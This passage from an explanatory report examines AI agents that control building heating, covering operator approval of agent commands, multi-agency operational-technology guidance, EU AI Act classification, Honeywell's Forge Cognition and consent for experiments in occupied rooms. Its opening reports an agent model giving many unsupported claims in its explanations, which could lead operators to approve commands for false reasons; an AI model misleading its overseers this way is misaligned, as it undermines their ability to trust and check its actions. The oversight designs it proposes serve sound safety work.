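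GLM-5.2's responses on the Korean plant contained many unsupported claims, so an operator who read only the agent's explanation could approve a command for a false reason. Fixed code should therefore write the current reading, the proposed value, the forecast and the number of recent changes into the approval request. The agent's explanation can appear below them, marked as the agent's.

Having people approve limits instead of individual commands makes better use of their attention. An operator might allow an office setpoint to move between 20 and 23 °C until Friday, with no more than 1 °C of change per hour. The agent could then act alone within those limits, and the program would request approval only if a command would exceed them, use a new device, or act on a forecast that came close to a health limit. This arrangement still needs a rule for unanswered requests, such as handing control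 to the fallback controller.

### Guidance from nine security agencies

CISA issued its guidance on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers *operational technology*, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies' definition explicitly includes building management systems.

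The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because a model may be unreliable and may invent a plausible but false answer. They also advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The guidance does not draw a precise line between safety decisions and ordinary ones. It uses "safety" to mean physical safety, so the warning seems to cover setting the maximum temperature for a nursery or deciding whether a boiler alarm is real, but not choosing between 21 and 22 °C for an office. On this reading, a model could choose a value within limits that an engineer has set, but should have no part in setting those limits.

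The agencies prefer designs in which the building's network sends data out and the AI has no standing access back in. This suits an agent that only gives advice, but an agent that changes setpoints needs a way to send commands in. A gateway that accepts only a few permitted commands would be a compromise. The agencies also recommend recording the AI's actions under an identity separate from any person's or machine's, so that investigators can tell whether the AI made a given change.

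The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. When buying a product with built-in AI, they advise owners to negotiate the right to switch off the AI features and to ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

All of this guidance is voluntary. The agencies wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure, so someone who connects a chatbot to a bedroom heater is unlikely to read it.

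### Heating under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but most of its detailed duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of heating. A reader could take this to include a building's boiler or air handler.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the entry much more narrowly. They take "supply of heating" to mean district heating or cooling by an operator that a member state has identified as a critical entity. The AI must also directly protect the physical integrity of the network. The entry therefore excludes equipment inside an ordinary home, school or office, and software that only makes a district network cheaper to run.

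This leaves a gap for people who depend on district heating. An agent that lowered the network's water temperature to save fuel could leave thousands of apartments cold without damaging a pipe, yet it would probably count as optimisation under the draft. The attack in Lviv, outside the EU, shows that ordinary heating controllers can cause such an outage.

The European Commission's only heating example, on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, is a robot that patrols a heating plant. The Commission considers the robot out of scope because it can detect problems but cannot act on them. That seems to conflict with the draft's list of safety functions, which includes detecting situations that may directly cause physical harm.

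Equipment inside a building can become high-risk by another route, as a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment before sale. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for example, AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance may qualify if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The draft excludes AI that only schedules heating to save energy if its failure would cause nothing worse than discomfort or higher bills.

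| System | Heating-supply entry | Product route |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that saves energy in an office | Outside | Outside if failure causes only discomfort or cost |
| AI that prevents dangerous pressure in a designated district network | Probably inside | Depends on the equipment |
| AI that tunes a household gas burner | Outside | Inside if failure could endanger people and the appliance needs independent assessment |

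The condition about discomfort matters for frail people, because a scheduling agent that turns off the heating in an older person's home in January may cause much worse than discomfort. Even then, the law would treat the agent as high-risk only if it were part of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment. The Commission expects that many smart home appliances will not meet all the conditions, but says that software sold separately, as an add-on or a remote service, can qualify if it meets them.

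Both drafts predate the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, systems intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance do not have a "safety function". But the amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules just by calling a burner controller an energy-saving feature.

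The amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains that infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside an agent might count as such a change. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, but it appears not to have done so as of early December.

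### Honeywell's Forge Cognition

Honeywell launched Forge Cognition in October 2026 with technology from Nvidia and Dell. The product adds AI agents and a simulated copy of the building to existing control systems. Honeywell advertises that the agents "autonomously coordinate actions" across a building's systems. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), customers can run the product in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time.

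Honeywell has not switched on the autonomous mode, so Forge Cognition belongs at the advice level for now. Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg that people would probably stay in the loop for the next two to three years, after which customers would decide when to change. He also said he would not deploy the agents without Honeywell's control system. Neither article explains which commands the semi-autonomous mode would allow or what limits would apply to them.

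The main test site is Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building in California. It has about 70,000 square metres of floor space, and the project includes 900 pieces of equipment there. Honeywell claims that its agents cut unnecessary alerts from the building management system by up to 90%. The figure of 90% to 95% false alarms is for the separate security and access system, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison.

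Honeywell's claim also omits the most important error rate, which is how often the agents classify real alarms as false. Suppose a building has 1,000 alarms a week, of which 50 are real. A filter that removes 90% of the false ones leaves 95 false alarms, which makes the real ones much easier to find. If it also hides 2% of the real alarms, operators miss one a week, and that one might be a boiler fault. Honeywell lets operators open each alarm and mark whether they agree with the agents' classification. An owner should ask how many real alarms the agents classified as false, and should keep fire, gas and freeze alarms outside the filter, because deciding that such an alarm is false looks like a safety decision by CISA's standard.

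Venkatarayalu said the agents had identified potential energy savings of close to 10%, which Nvidia has not yet achieved. Part of the savings would apparently come from stopping heating that kept running when the outdoor temperature was above 58 °F (14 °C). A language model may be useful for finding this waste, but an ordinary controller can stop it by switching heating off above a chosen outdoor temperature.

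Honeywell is also running pilots at a hotel in Dubai, a shopping centre in Singapore, Vanderbilt University in the United States and two of its own campuses. It has equipment at more than 300,000 sites, so the default mode it chooses could matter more than any single trial. Google also involves a person through Gemini's confirmation requests, but the users are residents with no training in building controls.

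### Experiments in occupied rooms

An agent that adjusts a room for comfort is meant to help the occupants, but one that switches a heater on or off to learn cause and effect may make them uncomfortable without benefiting them. There appears to be no official guidance specifically on such experiments. Neubauer and colleagues recommend a consent mechanism for occupants, but only in the context of systems that collect people's comfort preferences, where the main risk is to privacy.

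Asking everyone for consent is fair but often impractical, because people in the same room share the same air. If each of 25 people in a classroom has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Overruling that person would make the consent meaningless. Most tests should therefore take place in empty rooms, or stay within conditions that the occupants already experience. One reasonable division is this:

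| Test | Who must agree | Who must know | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Building manager | Anyone who might enter, such as cleaners | Anyone who enters |
| Occupied room, within its usual healthy range | Building manager | All occupants | Any occupant |
| Occupied room, outside its usual range but within health limits | Every occupant | All occupants | Any occupant or the person supervising |
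| Room with a baby or someone too ill to leave | Nobody: use an empty room or a simulator | – | – |

Employees and tenants may worry about refusing an employer or a landlord, so asking for their agreement needs extra care. They should be able to refuse without giving a reason or having their names recorded. A manager can often avoid the problem by running the test at the weekend.

Telling occupants about a test can change its result. Someone who knows that the heater will come on at 14:00 may open a window at 13:55. The experimenter can tell occupants the dates, temperature range and purpose, and explain that the exact times are random, so that they know what they are agreeing to but cannot predict when the heater will come on.

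The control that stops a test must not depend on the agent. A wall switch could write at the operator's priority level, which overrides the agent's, and return the room to its normal schedule. But stopping the heater doesn't cool the room at once. In the earlier room with a time constant of 5.6 hours, half of the added warmth would remain almost four hours later, so the test's limits must be safe even for people who ask to stop late. An independent thermometer should also end the test automatically, in case everyone has fallen asleep or left the room.

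Experimenters should record each early stop as a result. If people stop the hottest trials and the program discards those trials, the remaining data will make heating look more comfortable than it was. GRID can't include this evidence because it calculates satisfaction from a formula. A person's decision to stop a trial is more direct evidence of whether temperature affects satisfaction.

The records create a privacy problem because, as Neubauer and colleagues point out, data on people's presence and preferences fall under European data-protection law. Two of the seven comfort studies in their review used commercial cloud models to process such data, and another used a hosted GPT-3.5. A log of physical risk has to include whether a room was occupied, but a count of people is usually enough. The building's own computer can count them and send the agent only the number, or just "occupied" or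 "empty".
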